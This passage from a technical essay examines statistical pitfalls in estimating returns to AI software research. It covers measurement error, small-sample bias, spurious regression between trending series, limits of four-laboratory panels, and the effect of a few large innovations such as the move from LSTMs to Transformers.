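The previous year's value of the same proxy is another possible instrument, but only if its errors do not persist from year to year. Instruments are also the usual remedy when promising results attract more research, though Erdil and colleagues could not find a suitable one for chess.

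#### Bounds from two regressions

An analyst without an instrument can run the regression in both directions. Regressing ln A on the proxy gives a slope that is too low, while regressing the proxy on ln A and inverting the slope gives one that is too high. Hausman shows that the lower slope divided by the higher one equals R², the share of variation the regression explains.

In the example, suppose other influences on ln A have a standard deviation of 0.28, both in levels and in yearly changes. The regression in levels then bounds r between 1.28 and 1.31, while the regression in yearly changes bounds it between 0.24 and 2.8. The bounds in levels are narrow because both series have strong trends. They allow only for random error, so the true r could lie well outside them if the proxy drifted away from actual research effort.

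#### Estimating the noise

If the reliability ratio κ is known, dividing the slope by it removes the attenuation. But when κ is small, the corrected estimate depends heavily on the assumed amount of noise. In the example, the measured yearly changes have a total variance of 0.22, and the estimated slope is 0.24. An analyst who assumes that the errors have a standard deviation of 0.30 gets the correct r of 1.3. Assuming a standard deviation of 0.25 gives an r of 0.55, and assuming 0.32 gives 3.4.

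Griliches and Hausman show how to avoid guessing by comparing changes over different lengths of time. The one-year changes in the example have a covariance of 0.052 with progress and a variance of 0.22. For five-year changes the figures are 0.26 and 0.38. The noise adds the same amount to both variances, so it disappears from the difference between them:

(0.26 − 0.052)/(0.38 − 0.22) = 1.3

Griliches and Hausman's method requires measurement errors that are independent from year to year and equally large throughout. They designed it for data on many firms or people, where the covariances can be estimated fairly precisely. With one laboratory and ten years of data, each estimate would be so noisy that the result would mean little.

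None of these methods corrects for drift. Correcting for it requires better information about what the proxy leaves out, and companies have some of that information. Tadepalli notes that Anthropic has divided its model research into 378 kinds of task, weighted each by the staff time it takes, and rated how far AI has automated it. If Anthropic repeated this exercise over several years, the results could show how much research effort a staff count misses, but it has published only the aggregate shares.

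## Bias in elasticities estimated from few observations

Estimates of λ and β from a short record could be wrong on average even if an analyst knew the exact efficiency of the best software at every date and the true research effort behind it. Progress depends partly on luck, and a lucky year changes the starting point for every later year. The regression for λ and β does not allow for this effect.

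### The shortest usable record

With the minimum of four values of A, the logarithmic regression has three growth rates to fit three constants. The fitted equation then passes exactly through the data, so it gives no information about the size of the errors. Erdil and colleagues therefore require at least four growth rates, or five values of A, when the law includes random noise.

The degrees of freedom are the number of growth rates minus the number of fitted constants. The table shows how many standard errors a 95% interval should extend on either side of the estimate.

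| Growth rates | Degrees of freedom | Standard errors either side |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 12.71 |
| 6 | 3 | 3.18 |
| 7 | 4 | 2.78 |
| 10 | 7 | 2.36 |
| Very many | Very many | 1.96 |

A nominal 95% confidence interval computed with the critical value 1.96 would capture the true value about 86% of the time with three degrees of freedom and 88% with four.

Even a long record may be too short to separate λ from β. Erdil and colleagues calculate that the 67 yearly observations of American productivity separate the two only about as well as three observations would if productivity and research input were uncorrelated.

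### Why departures from the path seem to fade too quickly

Let z be the gap between ln A and its steady path. On the path, efficiency grows at g_A. A gap of z multiplies that growth rate by e^(−βz), so for small gaps

dz/dt = g_A e^(−βz) − g_A ≈ −βg_A z

The gap shrinks at a rate of βg_A a year, so the share that remains after one year, the persistence ρ, is e^(−βg_A). If β and g_A are both 1, ρ is 0.37, and a 10% lead over the path falls to about 3.7% a year later. An analyst who knows g_A can estimate ρ and then calculate β as −ln ρ divided by g_A.

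Researchers usually estimate ρ by regressing each year's gap on the previous year's. In a short record, this makes gaps seem to fade faster than they do. If good luck keeps efficiency above its path for most of a decade, the decade's average is also too high. Measured from that average, efficiency seems to keep returning to normal even though it mostly stayed above its path.

Hurwicz described this bias in 1950, and Kendall and Marriott and Pope worked out its approximate size in 1954. van Giersbergen (2004), in *On the Effect of Deterministic Terms on the Bias in Stable AR*, extended their result to series with a time trend. With n observations, the bias in ρ is approximately:

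- −2ρ/n if the analyst already knows the average
- −(1 + 3ρ)/n if the analyst estimates the average
- −(2 + 4ρ)/n if the analyst estimates both an average and a trend

With ten yearly observations and an estimated average, the bias in the example is −0.21. The typical estimate of ρ is then 0.16, which implies a β of about 1.8, when the true β is 1. The last column of the table shows the r an analyst would get by combining each β with a λ of 1 from other research. The true r is also 1.

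| Data | True ρ between observations | Typical estimate | Implied β | Implied r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years, yearly | 0.37 | 0.16 | 1.8 | 0.54 |
| The same, with a trend | 0.37 | 0.02 | 3.9 | 0.26 |
| 10 years, quarterly | 0.78 | 0.70 | 1.45 | 0.69 |
| The same, with a trend | 0.78 | 0.65 | 1.7 | 0.58 |
| 40 years, yearly | 0.37 | 0.32 | 1.15 | 0.87 |
| The same, with a trend | 0.37 | 0.28 | 1.3 | 0.79 |

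The rows with a trend are probably more realistic, because nobody knows the steady path in advance and an analyst normally has to fit it to the same data.

These formulas are approximations and may slightly understate the bias in very short series. In *Model-based bias correction for short AR(1) and AR(2) processes*, Sørbye, Nicolau and Rue (2020) simulated series of 15 observations with persistence ranging from −0.95 to 0.95. The average bias was −0.080, compared with −0.067 from the formula.

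Converting ρ into β adds an upward bias, because taking the logarithm magnifies errors in low estimates of ρ more than errors in high ones. If two records give ρ values of 0.17 and 0.57, their average is the correct 0.37, but the implied values of β are 1.77 and 0.56, which average 1.17. With only ten yearly observations, roughly three records in ten would give a negative ρ, from which the analyst could not calculate β.

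#### More frequent data

*Bias in the Estimation of the Mean Reversion Parameter in Continuous Time* (Yu, 2012) shows that the bias in the estimated rate at which gaps from the average fade depends mainly on the number of years in the record. Forty quarterly observations are therefore much less useful than forty yearly ones. Even when the analyst knows the average, the estimated rate is too high by about 2 divided by the number of years, or somewhat less if gaps fade slowly. For a true rate of 3 a year, three years of daily data give a bias of about 0.63.

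This could matter for Stockfish, whose 255 efficiency measurements cover only about 11 years. If gaps fade at about 0.09 a year, as Erdil and colleagues' estimates imply, Yu's formula gives an upward bias of about 0.10, so a simple regression would typically find a rate about twice the true one. Maximum likelihood would have the same bias, because it gives the same estimate as least squares in Yu's model. Erdil and colleagues fitted a more complicated model, whose bias may differ, but they did not apply a small-sample correction.

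### How the bias reaches r

When an analyst estimates λ and β together with the full logarithmic regression, the length of the intervals also matters. Part of any gap closes during the interval, so growth over a whole year responds less to the starting gap than growth at the first moment does. In the example, yearly data would give a β of 0.63 even with a very long record, and quarterly data would give 0.88. Small-sample bias partly cancels this error, but only by coincidence. In a ten-year record with an estimated average, it raises the two figures to 0.84 and 1.22.

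Overestimating β also raises the estimate of λ, as it does when measured efficiency is noisy. The estimate of r is still correct on a steady path, but otherwise it moves towards the ratio of efficiency growth to research input growth. With the quarterly figures above and a true r of 1, the estimate is about 0.86 if efficiency has grown half as fast as research input and 1.27 if it has grown twice as fast.

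Even when the estimate of r is right, forecasts of timing can be wrong. Suppose λ is 1.3 and β is 1, and a regression overestimates both by 22%. The estimated difference λ − β is then 0.37 instead of 0.30. In the simplest model, this shortens the predicted time until efficiency becomes infinite by 18%.

#### When progress attracts research

λ has a small-sample bias of its own if luck affects research input. Stambaugh, in *Predictive Regressions*, studied a similar problem in finance, where analysts try to predict stock returns from dividend yields. An unexpected rise in share prices produces a high return and also lowers the dividend yield used for the next prediction. The regression's error is therefore related to the next value of its explanatory variable.

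In AI, an unexpectedly good year may bring in money and staff. Suppose that, in logs, each extra unit of unexpected research input goes with 0.5 units of unexpected progress in the same year. The bias in λ is then 0.5 times the bias in the estimated persistence of research input. If that persistence is 0.8 and the analyst has ten observations, the bias in persistence is −0.34 and the bias in λ is −0.17. If the true λ is 1 and β is known, the estimate of λ would typically be 0.83, which makes the estimate of r 17% too low. The bias would be upward if laboratories hired more people after disappointing years.

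Adding separate variables for staff, experimental compute and outside research could make the estimates worse. Grubb and Symons show in *Bias in Regressions With a Lagged Dependent Variable* that the largest possible bias in estimated persistence rises in proportion to the number of outside variables in the regression.

### Taking logarithms of growth rates

The regression uses the logarithm of the growth rate, which falls more in a bad year than it rises in an equally good one. Suppose expected growth is 1 log point a year, but actual growth is either 0.8 or 1.2 with equal probability. The logarithm of expected growth is zero, but the average logarithm of actual growth is −0.02.

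A constant error of this kind would change only θ. But if expected growth falls to 0.5 and luck still adds or subtracts 0.2, the error grows to −0.09. Halving growth should lower the average logarithm by 0.69, but the average falls by 0.76. If research input has not changed and the true β is 1, the analyst estimates a β of 1.10.

The regression also cannot use periods in which efficiency did not improve, and an analyst who leaves them out keeps the luckier ones. Suppose expected growth is 1 log point a year, and luck has a standard deviation of 0.3 over a year and is independent from month to month. Yearly growth would almost never be negative, but the analyst would have to drop about 5% of quarters or 17% of months. Growth would then average 1.06 log points a year in the remaining quarters and 1.31 in the remaining months.

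Dropping periods of zero or negative growth also hides diminishing returns, because these periods are more common when growth is slow. If expected growth falls to 0.5 and the amount of luck stays the same, the analyst loses about 20% of quarters, and growth in the rest averages 0.71. Allowing for both distortions, the average logarithm falls by about 0.52 instead of 0.69, and a true β of 1 is estimated as roughly 0.75. With λ fixed at 1, the estimate of r would be 1.3 instead of 1. Taking logarithms can therefore push the estimate of β in either direction, depending on how often growth is zero or negative.

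Longer intervals would avoid most of the missing logarithms, but Erdil and colleagues call this fix rather unprincipled, and the regression needs short intervals. An analyst might use overlapping periods, such as 2015 to 2018 and 2016 to 2019, to keep the number of observations up. But Boudoukh, Israel and Richardson (2020), in *Biases in Long-Horizon Predictive Regressions*, find that overlapping periods produce more of Stambaugh's bias than separate ones, despite the greater number of observations.

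### Corrections and their costs

The jackknife, which Quenouille proposed in 1956, relies on the bias being roughly twice as large in half the data. The analyst estimates the persistence ρ from the full record and from each half, then doubles the full estimate and subtracts the average of the two half estimates. With forty yearly observations, and with the series' average also estimated, the typical full estimate is 0.315 and the typical half estimate is 0.263. The corrected value is 2 × 0.315 − 0.263, or about 0.37, which is the true persistence.

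In any one record, though, the estimates from each half are noisy, and with ten observations each half contains only five. Chambers (2012), in *Jackknife Estimation of Stationary Autoregressive Models*, warns that the jackknife can increase the typical size of the total error, which combines bias and variance. In Chambers's simulations it could also reduce the total error, but this took more and shorter blocks than were best for removing bias.

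Sørbye and colleagues instead used simulation to measure how far estimates typically fall below the true value. They generated 10,000 series for each of 191 values of persistence, estimated the persistence of every series, and fitted a curve that converts an estimate into a corrected value. With 15 observations, the correction nearly eliminated the average bias but raised the variance from 0.055 to 0.084. The typical total error rose from 0.263 to 0.286, so individual estimates became slightly less accurate. With 30 observations, the correction removed the bias and raised the total error only from 0.171 to 0.174.

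To address the bias that Stambaugh described, Amihud and Hurvich (2009), in *Predictive Regressions*, add an estimate of the explanatory variable's unexpected changes to the regression. Here, the added term would be the part of research input that its own past does not predict. The extra coefficient uses up another degree of freedom, so with seven growth rates, the interval would extend 3.18 standard errors either side of the estimate instead of 2.78.

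Exact small-sample intervals are a more cautious option. Andrews's *Exactly Unbiased Estimation of First Order Autoregressive-Unit Root Models* provides them for the persistence of series with normally distributed errors, along with an estimate that is equally likely to be too high or too low. For each possible value of the true persistence, the method calculates how estimates would vary across samples of the same length. The interval contains every value for which the actual estimate would not be unusually high or low.

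These corrections can greatly change the conclusions. *Approximately Median-Unbiased Estimation of Autoregressive Models* (Andrews and Chen, 1994) applied a related method to 14 American economic series. For eight, the corrected persistence was one, meaning a shock never fades.

For AI software, a persistence of one would mean that β is zero and r has no upper limit. With 15 observations, Sørbye and colleagues' method raises any persistence estimate that is above 0.5 to nearly one. If an analyst estimated a yearly persistence of 0.55 from 15 observations, with g_A equal to 1 and λ fixed at 1, r would be 1.7 before the correction and extremely large after it.

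## Trending series and misleading regressions

A series with a persistence of one is a random walk. Each value equals the previous value plus a random step, and nothing pulls the series back towards an average or a trend. Two unrelated random walks often drift in the same direction for years, and an analyst who regresses one on the other will then find what looks like a strong relationship, a problem known as spurious regression.

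The problem matters for r because log efficiency and log research input have both risen almost in a straight line. A regression of one on the other fits very well, but so would a regression of log efficiency on almost anything else that grew steadily over the same years.

### Unrelated series that appear related

Granger and Newbold (1974), in *Spurious Regressions in Econometrics*, showed how often a regression finds a significant relationship between unrelated series. They generated two independent random walks of 50 observations each, regressed one on the other, and repeated this 100 times. The true slope was always zero, so the t-statistic (the estimated slope divided by its standard error) should have exceeded about 2 in absolute value in 5% of runs, but it did so in about three-quarters. Its average absolute value was 4.5 instead of the expected 0.8, and Granger and Newbold calculated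 that an analyst should require a t-statistic of 11.2 before calling such a slope significant.

Adding explanatory variables made the problem worse. The standard test wrongly indicated a relationship in 76% of runs with one unrelated random walk as the explanatory variable and in 96% with five. The average R² rose from 0.26 to 0.59. When Granger and Newbold used changes between consecutive observations instead of levels, the false positive rate fell to between 2% and 10%.

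*Understanding spurious regressions in econometrics* (Phillips, 1986) explained these results mathematically. With two independent random walks, the estimated slope doesn't converge to zero as the sample grows, but the usual standard error keeps shrinking because its formula treats every observation as new information. The t-statistic therefore grows with the square root of the sample size, so four times as much data typically doubles it. *Spurious Regressions with Stationary Series* (Granger, Hyung and Jeon, 1998) reports simulations in which the false positive rate for random walks was 77% with 100 observations and 97.6% with 10,000.

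### Wandering series and fixed trends

A series can also rise because it has a fixed trend, meaning it follows a straight line and returns to it after every disturbance. A random walk with upward drift looks much the same on a chart, but a lucky year raises it permanently. If yearly luck has a standard deviation of 0.3 log points, the random walk will typically be 0.9 log points away from its original line after nine years.

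Fixed trends produce larger t-statistics than random walks do. *Spurious Regression*, a review by Ventosa-Santaulària (2009), reports that doubling the length of the record multiplies the typical t-statistic by about 1.4 for random walks without drift, 2 for random walks with drift, and 2.8 for fixed trends. If ln A grows at g_A and some other series grows at g_P, plotting the first against the second gives a nearly straight line with a slope of g_A/g_P, even if the two are unrelated. A regression of ln A on ln I in levels therefore gives roughly the ratio of their growth rates, and its excellent fit is not evidence that research caused the progress.

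The remedy depends on the type of trend. If the trends are fixed, an analyst can add the date to the regression. The slope then depends only on whether efficiency was above its trend line when research input was above its own. If the series are random walks, their departures from a fitted line still wander and can produce a spurious result. Durlauf and Phillips (1988), in *Trends versus Random Walks in Time Series Analysis*, analysed the effects of fitting fixed trends to series that don't have them.

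A short record rarely shows which type of trend a series has. Ventosa-Santaulària also warns that standard tests too often classify a series as a random walk when it has a fixed trend with a break. Research input may well have had such a break when laboratories began hiring rapidly after ChatGPT's release.

### A placebo test for research input

Suppose efficiency, A, grows by 0.92 log points a year for ten years, with departures of about 0.3 log points from a straight line. Any series that rises in a straight line will then explain about 99% of the variation in ln A.

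Economists have illustrated this point with absurd examples. Ventosa-Santaulària recounts one in which cumulative rainfall appears to explain the British price level, and another in which the cumulative number of sunspots explains national income with an R² of 0.82.

An analyst could run the same kind of placebo test on r by replacing research input with a series that cannot have affected AI, such as cumulative rainfall. But a single placebo might fit well or badly by luck. A better test is to generate perhaps 1,000 artificial series with the same average growth, variability and persistence as measured research input. The analyst then repeats the regression with each one and counts how many fit at least as well as the real series.

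If 400 of the 1,000 placebos fit as well as the real series, its good fit is not evidence that research input matters. If only ten do, efficiency has probably followed the irregularities in research input, for example by speeding up after a hiring surge. Something else could still have caused both changes, such as a new generation of chips that attracted researchers and made their experiments easier.

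The placebos would also give values of r. If efficiency grows by 0.92 a year, a placebo that grows by 0.30 a year gives an r of about 3.1, and one that grows by 1.3 gives about 0.7. Estimating λ and β by regression has the same problem. If the growth rate of A has no trend, the fitted effects of ln A and the placebo must roughly cancel over time, so the fitted λ/β is close to g_A/g_P.

Failing the test would mean that the estimate of r depends on assuming that growth in measured research input caused the growth in efficiency. It would not mean that research is useless, since researchers write the software. Such failures seem common, because the measures of research input that Erdil and colleagues tried often did not improve on a model that leaves research out.

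### Serial correlation and the effective sample size

Series that always return to their trends can still mislead if they return slowly. Serial correlation means that a departure from trend in one year partly carries over to the next. If neighbouring years have a correlation of ρ, the average of n observations is about as precise as the average of

n(1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ)

independent ones. For ten yearly points with a ρ of 0.7, this gives an effective sample size of 10 × 0.3/1.7, or about 1.8. The formula is an approximation for long series, and an exact calculation for ten points gives 2.4, which is hardly better.

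For a regression between two series, the product of their persistences determines the loss of precision. Granger and colleagues prove that the usual formula understates the variance of the slope by a factor of

(1 + ρ₁ρ₂)/(1 − ρ₁ρ₂)

when the series are unrelated. If both persistences are 0.7, the factor is 2.9, so ten points are worth about 3.4. The problem disappears if either series has no persistence.

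In their simulations, two unrelated series with persistences of 0.75 appeared related about 30% of the time, and the rate was nearly the same with 100 observations as with 10,000. With persistences of 0.9, the rate was slightly above 50%. A formula that Granger and Newbold quote gives an average R² of 0.47 for two unrelated series of 20 observations with persistences of 0.9.

A common warning sign is a low Durbin–Watson statistic. The statistic is about 2 when the residuals have no serial correlation and close to zero when they have strong positive serial correlation. It averaged 0.32 in Granger and Newbold's simulations with one explanatory random walk. They argued that a low value means the equation is wrong, however high its R².

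#### Why robust standard errors are too small

Many analysts keep the regression and correct its standard error for serial correlation. The usual correction, named after the economists Whitney Newey and Kenneth West, estimates how strongly each residual is related to the ones shortly before it and enlarges the standard error accordingly.

The correction works poorly in short samples because it includes only a few past observations and gives less weight to the more distant ones. Under the rule that Granger and colleagues used, it would use lags of up to two years in a ten-year record. If the true persistence is 0.7, serial correlation makes the variance of an average 4.2 times as large, but the correction multiplies it by only 2.3.

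The residuals also look less persistent than the true departures from trend, because the fitted line absorbs some of the slow movement. The small-sample formula for a series with an estimated average and trend implies that a true persistence of 0.7 typically appears as about 0.22 in ten observations. Using that estimate, the correction multiplies the variance by only about 1.3, so the standard error is still only about 57% of what it should be.

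Even with 100 observations, the correction reduced Granger and colleagues' false positive rate only from 29% to 16.5% at a persistence of 0.75, and from 77% to 62% for random walks. In Ventosa-Santaulària's simulations of two independent series with fixed trends and 100 observations, the rate was 99% with or without the correction.

Granger and colleagues recommend adding past values of the variables to the regression instead. This is better in principle, but each added value uses up a degree of freedom, and a ten-year record has few.

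### When a shared trend is informative

These warnings do not apply when two series are cointegrated, meaning that each wanders but some combination of them does not. The Jones law of motion predicts that efficiency and research input are cointegrated whenever β is positive. Efficiency then tends to return to its steady path, so the gap between ln A and r ln I should not keep growing.

If the series are cointegrated, a regression in levels estimates r with unusual precision. The trend is then the most useful part of the data, because it shows how efficiency responded to a very large change in research input.

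The table shows how much depends on this assumption. Research input grows by 0.86 log points a year. In the first row, the gap is independent from year to year, with a standard deviation of 0.5. In the second, it is a random walk whose yearly steps have the same standard deviation. The reported standard error is what the usual formula would typically give.

| Behaviour of the gap | Actual error in r, 10 years | Reported standard error, 10 years | Actual error in r, 20 years | Reported standard error, 20 years |
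|---|---|---|---|---|
| Returns to normal | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Wanders | 0.20 | 0.06 | 0.14 | 0.03 |

Doubling the length of the record cuts the error by almost two-thirds if the gap returns to normal, but by only 30% if the gap wanders. A longer record also makes the reported standard error even more misleading when the gap wanders. With ten years of data, an analyst would report nearly the same standard error in both cases, although the actual error is more than three times as large when the gap wanders.

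Phillips later defended regressions between trending series on different grounds, arguing in *Spurious Regression Unmasked* that one trending series can validly describe another even if they are independent. In that sense, an r of 1.07 may be a good summary of how efficiency and staff numbers have grown. But forecasters use r to predict what would happen if AI made research input grow much faster, and a description of past trends cannot support that prediction unless research input caused the progress.

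#### Testing for cointegration with ten observations

The standard test, which Robert Engle and Clive Granger devised, regresses ln A on ln I and then estimates the persistence of the residuals. If the persistence is clearly below one, the analyst concludes that the two series are cointegrated.

The test requires unusually strong evidence because fitting the line by least squares already makes the residuals look small and stable. With ten observations, the t-statistic has to be below about −4, which requires an estimated persistence of about −0.3. At that value, efficiency tends to overshoot its path each time it returns. An estimated persistence of zero, with every gap closing completely within a year, would give a t-statistic of only about −3.

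In the earlier example, where small-sample bias typically lowers a persistence of 0.37 to about 0.02, the test would detect the relationship in only about one in six ten-year records. Failing to find cointegration is therefore very weak evidence against it.

A positive result from a cointegration test is not reliable either. Ventosa-Santaulària reports that the test can find cointegration between independent series if their trends have breaks, and that how often this happens depends on details the analyst doesn't know. A sudden change in the growth of research input could therefore produce a false positive.

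#### What differencing discards

Differencing, or regressing the yearly change in ln A on the yearly change in ln I, removes most spurious relationships. Granger and Newbold describe a study of British consumption between 1947 and 1962, a record about as long as those for AI. The R² (adjusted for the number of variables) was 0.99 in levels but −0.03 in yearly changes.

Differencing makes the estimate of r much less precise for AI, because nearly all the variation in research input comes from its trend. In the earlier example, the variance of research input was about 6 in levels but only 0.04 in yearly changes. If r is 1.3 and the gap wanders as in the table, then even with perfect measurements the standard error of r rises from 0.20 in levels to 0.88 in changes, where the 95% interval runs from about −0.8 to 3.4.

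An analyst can recover most of the precision by leaving the constant out of the differenced regression, which brings the standard error back down to about 0.19. But the constant represents progress that would have continued even if research input had stopped growing. An analyst who leaves it out assumes there is no such progress, which is what the regression was meant to test.

Granger and Newbold recommend running the regression in both levels and differences and interpreting the results together. If the level regression gives a precise r of 1.3 and the differenced regression gives a range from −0.8 to 3.4, the two results are consistent, but the precision of the level estimate comes entirely from the trend.

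### Four laboratories over eleven years

Pooling data from several laboratories is another way to get more observations. Whitfill and Wu used 27 yearly observations from four laboratories between 2014 and 2024 to study whether researchers and research compute can replace each other, rather than to estimate r. The answer determines whether an r above one would be enough for a software intelligence explosion.

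If automated researchers and chips are substitutes, more researchers can make up for a fixed supply of chips, and the usual condition applies. If they are complements, the fixed supply of chips eventually limits research no matter how many automated researchers there are. In Whitfill and Wu's model, an explosion then requires a negative β, meaning that new ideas become easier to find as software improves. They consider this fairly implausible.

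The elasticity of substitution, σ, is the percentage by which research compute per employee rises when wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute. The inputs are substitutes if σ is above one and complements if it is below one. Whitfill and Wu estimated it from

ln(research compute/staff) = constant + σ ln(wage/compute price)

with a separate constant for each laboratory. Their second version assumes that researchers need experiments close to the size of the largest models, so that each useful experiment takes more compute as models grow. It adds the logarithm of training compute to the right-hand side.

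The two versions give opposite answers. Standard errors are in brackets.

| Data | Observations | σ, compute version | σ, large-experiment version |
|---|---|---|---|
| All laboratories and years | 27 | 2.58 (0.34) | −0.10 (0.18) |
| 2020 onwards | 16 | 1.49 (0.67) | −0.77 (0.46) |
| DeepMind only | 11 | 2.30 (0.56) | −0.01 (0.28) |
| Compute prices calculated differently | 27 | 0.89 (0.10) | −0.13 (0.12) |

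Whitfill and Wu say these checks give results qualitatively similar to their main ones. That seems too generous for the compute version, since the estimate falls below one with different compute prices and is less than one standard error above one in the data from 2020.

Trends could explain much of the disagreement. Compute became far cheaper relative to wages over the period, while laboratories used more of it per employee. Regressing one such series on the other will give a large positive slope whether or not the price change caused the rise in compute per employee. Giving each laboratory its own constant removes lasting differences between laboratories, but not a trend the laboratories share. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that the growth of training compute explains much of the variation.

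They also point out that adding training compute should not change σ if the first version is right. The drop from 2.58 to −0.10 therefore counts against the first version, but it doesn't make the second reliable. Because Whitfill and Wu set research compute to a third of training compute, the second regression has training compute on both sides, and its R² of 0.98 is partly automatic. The same assumption fixes the number of large experiments a laboratory can run, although the second version is meant to measure how laboratories trade those experiments against staff. Whitfill and Wu warn that this estimate could be badly wrong if the true ratio changed.

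#### What four clusters permit

Whitfill and Wu clustered their standard errors by laboratory, which allows a laboratory's errors to be correlated across years in any way but assumes that errors are uncorrelated between laboratories. A new generation of chips that changed spending at all four laboratories in the same year would violate that assumption.

Clustering also makes precision depend on the number of laboratories rather than the number of observations. With four clusters, a common rule is to use three degrees of freedom, so a 95% interval extends 3.18 standard errors either side of the estimate. The interval for σ is then 1.5 to 3.7 in the compute version and −0.7 to 0.5 in the large-experiment version. Whitfill and Wu also give larger standard errors of 0.66 and 0.42, which allow for uncertainty in the underlying data. These widen the intervals to 0.5 to 4.7 and −1.4 to 1.2, both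 of which include 1.

Even these intervals may be too narrow, because the laboratories contribute very unequal amounts of data. DeepMind alone accounts for 11 of the 27 observations.

A more cautious test, the wild cluster bootstrap, usually flips the signs of all of a laboratory's residuals together and checks how often the result is as strong as the original. Four laboratories allow only 16 combinations of signs, and two of them always match the original strength, so the p-value cannot fall below 2/16, or 0.125, however clear the pattern is. At least six laboratories would be needed to reach the usual 5% threshold.

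Longer records exist outside AI. Growiec and colleagues used 52 years of American data to estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.7 to 0.8 between research capital and research labour. They considered an official series that started in 1999 too short for studying long-run patterns, although it covered about twice as many years as Whitfill and Wu's panel. Their estimate suggests that equipment and researchers are complements, but laboratory equipment across a whole economy may be a poor guide to compute in AI.

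Forecasters have mostly treated the question as open. Chan and colleagues call the evidence on compute bottlenecks mixed and say it is unclear whether experiments must grow with the largest models. Tadepalli says Whitfill and Wu's estimates range from perfect complements to substitutes, and uses a σ of 0.61 from an existing economic model of AI automation, with a range from 0 to 0.83. That range excludes substitutes, so the finding that σ accounts for only 2% of the uncertainty about an intelligence explosion does not cover the possibility that Whitfill and Wu's first version is right.

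## Progress that comes in a few large steps

Suppose an analyst had a perfect daily record of software efficiency over ten years, and efficiency had risen in ten steps, one for each innovation. The record would contain about 3,650 observations, but on nearly every day efficiency would be the same as the day before. The analyst would have only the ten steps from which to estimate how quickly research produces innovations. If they came at random times, another decade of the same research could easily have produced seven or thirteen.

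This uncertainty remains even if the analyst knows exactly how much efficiency grew, because the past decade may have been lucky or unlucky.

### How the number and size of innovations limit precision

Suppose research produces N innovations on average over the period, and each one raises ln A. The average rise is m and its standard deviation is c times m, so c (the coefficient of variation) measures how unequal the innovations are. Total growth averages Nm. Random variation in the number of innovations adds Nm² to the variance of total growth, and variation in their sizes adds Nc²m². Taking the square root of the sum and dividing by Nm gives the relative error of the growth rate:

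√((1 + c²)/N)

With a c of 1, the relative error is 45% for ten innovations and 14% for a hundred. For an r of 1.15, these are standard errors of 0.51 and 0.16, before any measurement error. Measuring efficiency more often would not reduce these standard errors. If innovations came at regular intervals, only their sizes would vary, and the relative errors would fall to 32% and 10%.

For an actual list of innovations, the equivalent of N/(1 + c²) is the effective number of innovations,

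(Σw)²/Σw²

where w is the log gain from each one. Ten equal gains count as ten innovations. If one of the ten supplies half the total and the other nine share the rest equally, they count as only 3.6. The relative error is one divided by the square root of the effective number, or 53% in this case.

Very unequal gains seem to be normal in AI. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, wrote in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025) that every leading company regularly finds small improvements of about 1.2-fold, sometimes twofold ones, and occasionally tenfold ones. He did not give exact frequencies, but if a company found, for example, twenty small improvements, four medium ones and one large one, the 25 would count as about ten equal-sized ones. The large one would supply 26% of the growth but 67% of the variance.

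### The move from LSTMs to Transformers

The estimates by Ho and colleagues imply that language models became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to account for this gain by training small models with and without particular innovations.

Researchers began with a modern Transformer of 3.6 million parameters, replaced one component at a time with an older version, and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss. Most of the differences were small. A newer activation function improved efficiency 1.17-fold, a newer way of encoding word positions improved it 1.44-fold, and different learning-rate schedules changed it by less than 5%. The largest gains, from moving a normalisation step and from a better optimiser, were a little under twofold.

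The gains also overlapped. Multiplying the separate results for four of the changes predicts a 3.4-fold gain, but reversing all four together made the model only 1.33 times less efficient. Adding up the log gains from separate tests would therefore overstate the combined log gain from these changes about fourfold. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that an old component may work worse in a modern design than it did in its original one.

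They then compared Transformers with LSTMs, an older design that processes text one piece at a time. The Transformers had between 1.6 million and 29 million parameters. An LSTM needed about six times as much compute as a Transformer to reach a loss of 5.3, and 26 times as much to reach a better loss of 4.4. The Transformer's advantage therefore grew with scale, whereas the smaller innovations gave about the same gain at every scale tested.

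Gundlach and colleagues fitted curves to these results and extrapolated them to the compute of leading models. The experiments used at most about 10^18 operations, and the extrapolation for 2023 reached 1.3 × 10^22. In the revised version of their paper, the total gain at that scale is 3,360-fold. The move from LSTMs to Transformers accounts for a 352-fold gain, or 72% of the total growth in log points.

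Another 3.7-fold gain, or 16%, comes from "Chinchilla rebalancing". An influential 2020 rule, named after Jared Kaplan, had led developers to spend most of their additional compute on larger models. The Chinchilla study of 2022 found that they should increase training data as quickly as model size. Gundlach and colleagues calculated this gain from published formulas, without new experiments.

The original version of the paper extrapolated further, to 2 × 10^23 operations in 2025. The total gain at that point is 21,400-fold. Measured in logs, the Transformer accounts for 68% of this gain and Chinchilla for 23%.

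The effective number of innovations is 1.8 with the 2023 shares and 1.9 with the 2025 shares. A value of 1.8 implies a relative error of about 75%, so an r of 1.15 would have a standard error of 0.86. The formula is only a rough guide for so few innovations, but an exact calculation also shows wide uncertainty. If large innovations arrive at random and two arrive in a decade, the 95% interval for the average number per decade runs from 0.24 to 7.2.

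The Transformer combined several ideas, which could be counted separately. Splitting its contribution into five equal parts would raise the effective number for 2023 to about seven. But if the ideas were useful mainly in combination, their gains arrived together and still count as one when estimating how often such gains arrive.

The extrapolation is also uncertain. Gundlach and colleagues varied the difference between the two fitted slopes by 25% in either direction while keeping the results at 10^16 operations fixed. The total gain for 2023 then ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. Over 11 years, with research staff growing by 0.86 log points a year, this corresponds to an r between 0.65 and 1.11. Better settings for the LSTMs might also narrow the gap, since researchers have spent far more effort learning to scale Transformers. In a review for Epoch AI, Ho adds that the effect of scale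 might change over the five untested orders of magnitude.

#### Smooth growth from one idea

A single innovation can produce years of steady measured progress if its benefit grows with compute. According to the fitted curves, each tenfold increase in a Transformer's compute multiplies its advantage over an LSTM by about 2.4. As developers build larger models, efficiency measured against LSTMs keeps rising even if nobody discovers anything new. A smooth rise in measured efficiency is therefore weak evidence that many innovations contributed to it.

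Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with a series of increasingly large Transformers that use a mixture-of-experts design, in which only part of the model processes each piece of text. They assume that this design gives a constant twofold gain over an ordinary Transformer. The efficiency of the series grows by about 63% a year, or 0.49 log points, when measured against LSTMs, but does not grow at all when measured against ordinary Transformers. Dividing by staff growth of 0.86 therefore gives an r of 0.57 with the LSTM baseline and zero with the Transformer baseline, even though the models being measured are the same.

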